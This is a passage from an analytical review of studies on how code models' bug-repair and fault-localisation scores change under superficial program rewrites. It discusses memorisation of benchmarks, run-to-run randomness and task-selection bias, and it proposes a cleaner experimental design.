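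There is also direct evidence that a model answered from memory. After Ma and colleagues renamed the function in one bug, GPT-3.5 repeatedly submitted the same fix with the old function name in both repair systems, although the fix no longer worked. Confusion about the new name alone would be unlikely to produce the old one. Ma and colleagues also confirmed that StarCoder2's public training data contained the Defects4J projects.

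### Old bugs and newer ones

Memorization should matter less for recent code. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compares old and newer bugs. It uses only nine changes that programmers would find natural, such as replacing a name with a synonym or a `for` loop with a `while` loop. The study prompted each model ten times on every original and ten times on its variant, and counted only bugs that the model had fixed at least once in the original form.

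On Defects4J, all seven models did worse on the variants, by about 4 to 16 points. They also tested three of the models on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023:

| Model | Defects4J, originals → variants | GitBug-Java, originals → variants | GitBug-Java bugs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% | 68.1% → 68.4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% | 50.6% → 52.4% | 17 |
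| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% → 51.4% | 55.3% → 46.7% | 15 |

The drop disappears for the two stronger models on the newer bugs in GitBug-Java, as it would if memory had caused it. With so few bugs, however, a loss of 4 or 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The models may also have seen some of these bugs in training, since the bugs date from January to October 2023 and the models' training data runs to October or November of that year, though newer bugs have probably had less time to spread through copies and discussions.

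De Koning and colleagues looked for a second sign of memorization in the four open models, using the probability that each model assigns to the text of the original file. A model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. For all four, the score dropped most on the fifth of the bugs whose files had the highest probability. This supports memorization but does not establish it, because a model also assigns high probability to ordinary-looking code it was not trained on, and a rewrite makes such code look less ordinary. For three of the four, the drop grew again for the files with the lowest probability, which memorization cannot explain.

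Chen and colleagues found equal scores on tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which suggests the same thing, but the model solved too few of those tasks for this to be conclusive.

Comparing variants with one another removes much of this problem. If neither version was ever public, the model has no stored answer to either, so memory can't favour one of them. Suppose a model solves 80% of the originals, 60% of the variants with neutral names and 50% of those with misleading names. The 20-point drop from originals to neutral names may come from memory, sensitivity or both. The 10-point drop from neutral to misleading names is much better evidence of sensitivity to misleading names. Some memory can survive a light rewrite, as GPT-3.5's old function name shows, but it should help with both versions. However, this comparison can't detect harm that all the variants share.

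Ma and colleagues took a step in this direction by making five new programs for each of the 217 bugs. Each of the 12 combinations fixed all five programs for between 39% and 81% of the bugs, and none of the five for fewer than 5%. The five programs share only a bug pattern, so they are not strictly variants, and failing on some of them is not clear evidence of sensitivity. But the comparison does not include a published original, on which scores could be inflated.

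### How many of the lost successes would have been lost anyway

Haroon and colleagues tested ten models on 750,013 fault-localisation tasks built from about 1,300 Python and Java programs. After superficial changes to the programs, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before. Memorisation can't account for much of this, because the researchers planted the faults themselves, but chance might. A fault was included if a model found it just once, and Haroon and colleagues do not report rerunning the models on the unchanged programs to see how many of those faults they would miss anyway.

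A model that finds each fault with 70% probability, whatever the program, will find about 700 faults in 1,000 programs with one fault each. If researchers give it those 700 programs again, unchanged, it will find about 490 of the faults and miss 210, or 30% of its earlier successes. A study that had rewritten the programs between the two runs would have counted all 210 misses as evidence of sensitivity.

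A real model finds some faults reliably and others hardly ever, which makes its successes more repeatable. If m is its average chance of success and v is the variance of that chance between tasks, then

- share of successes that a rerun would repeat = m + v / m

In the example, v is 0 and the share is 70%. The models that Haroon and colleagues tested found far fewer faults, about 26% on a simple average over models, languages and kinds of fault. How many of these a rerun would miss depends on how the chances are spread:

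| How the model reaches about 26% | Found faults that a rerun would miss |
|---|---|
| The same 26% chance on every fault | 74% |
| A 90% chance on a quarter of the faults, 5% on the rest | 22% |
| Certain on 26% of the faults, no chance on the rest | 0% |

Noise could therefore account for almost none of the 78% or most of it. Knowing how random the models' output was would help narrow this down, but Haroon and colleagues do not report the temperature, the setting that controls that randomness.

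Their results for different amounts of change give a rough clue. When they applied a kind of change once to a Python program, the models still found 42.9% of the faults on average, compared with 29.3% when they applied it eight times. In Java, the figures were 15.8% and 8.6%. This fall is good evidence of real sensitivity, because luck alone would leave the rate constant. But each extra application lowered the rate by only about 2 points in Python and 1 in Java. Extending those trends back to zero applications gives about 45% and 17%, whereas the score on the originals is 100% by construction. Either the first edit lowers the score far more than any later one, or the models would have missed many of the faults with no edit.

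The kinds of change also differ by more than luck can explain. The models found 29.0% of the faults after misleading renaming, 25.6% after misleading comments and 20.4% after inserted dead code. These gaps of 3 to 9 points are a safer basis for conclusions than the 78%, but they measure only how much worse one change is than another.

Luck also complicates the comparison between models. Haroon and colleagues report that the open models lost the most, and take this as a sign that the closed models are more robust. But the open models also found fewer faults to begin with, and a model with a lower success rate will usually repeat a smaller share of its successes. Part of the difference may therefore come from the open models being weaker at the task, rather than more sensitive to superficial changes.

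Repeated runs separate the effect of a rewrite from random failures. Mahmud and colleagues ran every original 20 times so they could subtract the failures that occur without any change. De Koning and colleagues used ten prompts before and ten after the rewrite, so they could also identify individual bugs where luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in the Java library Jsoup on all ten prompts before the rewrite and on none after it.

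### Tasks chosen because a model had solved them

Even a perfectly repeatable model can appear sensitive if the test includes only programs it has already solved. Suppose two models, X and Y, each solve 60% of all versions of all programs and give the same result on every run. Solving one version of a program makes a model no more likely to solve another, and the two models' successes are unrelated. Researchers keep only the programs whose original version X solved. X then scores 100% on the originals and 60% on the variants, while Y scores 60% on both. X's score falls by 40 points and Y's stays the same, although the models are equally sensitive. Rerunning the originals would not remove this difference, because X would solve them every time.

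This affects the comparison between models in the experiment of Mahmud and colleagues, who kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved. Their 20 fresh runs on each original task remove the luck in that selection, but not any advantage that Opus has on the originals. The selection should therefore make Opus look more sensitive than the other three models. It may explain part of Opus's large drop on SWE-bench Pro in mini-SWE agent, but not all of it, because Opus lost less than any other model on the same tasks in OpenCode.

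Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved, which creates the same bias against that model. The fault-localisation study instead retested each model on the faults it had found itself. This avoids favouring one model, but it means the models faced different sets of faults. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 83% of the off-by-one faults in Java and Qwen2.5-Coder found 4%, so Qwen was retested on only a handful of these faults, while Claude's retest included some that most of the other models had missed.

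Selection and luck can also combine, and the effect is large for weak models. De Koning and colleagues kept a bug if the model fixed it at least once in ten prompts on the original. If the chance of success on each prompt is p, then the average success rate on the bugs that pass this test is

- p / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

StarCoder2 succeeded on 6.1% of prompts for the variants. If its true chance was also 6.1% on each original, the formula gives 13.1% for the originals that remain after selection. Its actual success rate on those originals was 13.9%, so selection alone could account for about 7 of the 7.8 points it appeared to lose. The bias is negligible for a bug that a model fixes half the time, so it barely affects Claude's result. It is also much too small to explain the 16-point fall of Llama 3.1 8B.

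Testing only bugs that every system has already fixed gives better protection against counting lucky fixes. In a pilot experiment, Ma and colleagues picked three bugs at random from those that all 12 combinations of repair system and model had fixed, then added or removed comments. Of the 144 runs on the altered programs, 70 failed. One bug was still fixed in 40 of its 48 runs, but another in only 5 of 48. If each combination had only an even chance of fixing the second bug in its original form, the chance of all 12 fixing it would be 1 in 4,096. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for that drop, though three bugs are too few to show how common such cases are.

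### A test without an original

These problems arise because one version of each program, unlike the others, was public, or the model had already solved it, or both. Researchers could avoid this by taking programs written after the models' training data ends, choosing them without looking at any model's results, and preparing ten equivalent, unpublished versions of each.

They would then run a model at least twice on every version. The single run per variant that Mahmud and colleagues used is better for measuring the average loss, but it can't reveal whether a failure came from the variant or from luck. In their notation, σ² is the variance in the chance of success between versions of a program, and ν is the average variance between runs on the same version. Two runs on the same version give different results with probability 2ν, and two runs on different versions with probability 2(σ² +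 ν). Subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the version:

- agreement on the same version − agreement across versions = 2σ²

Suppose two runs on the same version agree 90% of the time and two runs on different versions agree 84% of the time. Then 2σ² is 0.06 and σ is about 0.17, so changing the version typically raises or lowers the model's chance of success by about 17 percentage points. For a model that ignores superficial differences, σ would be 0, regardless of how accurate the model is or how much its results vary between runs on the same version.

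With 100 programs, ten versions of each and two runs per version, the experiment would take 2,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 2,160 that Mahmud and colleagues used for each pairing of model and harness. It could detect a typical swing of roughly 10 points. To learn which changes cause failures, researchers would record the changes in each version. They would also publish the number of programs on which the model succeeded with one version and failed with another, so that readers could calculate any of the measures. They would have to write new programs for each generation of models, because the published ones would end up in the next training set.
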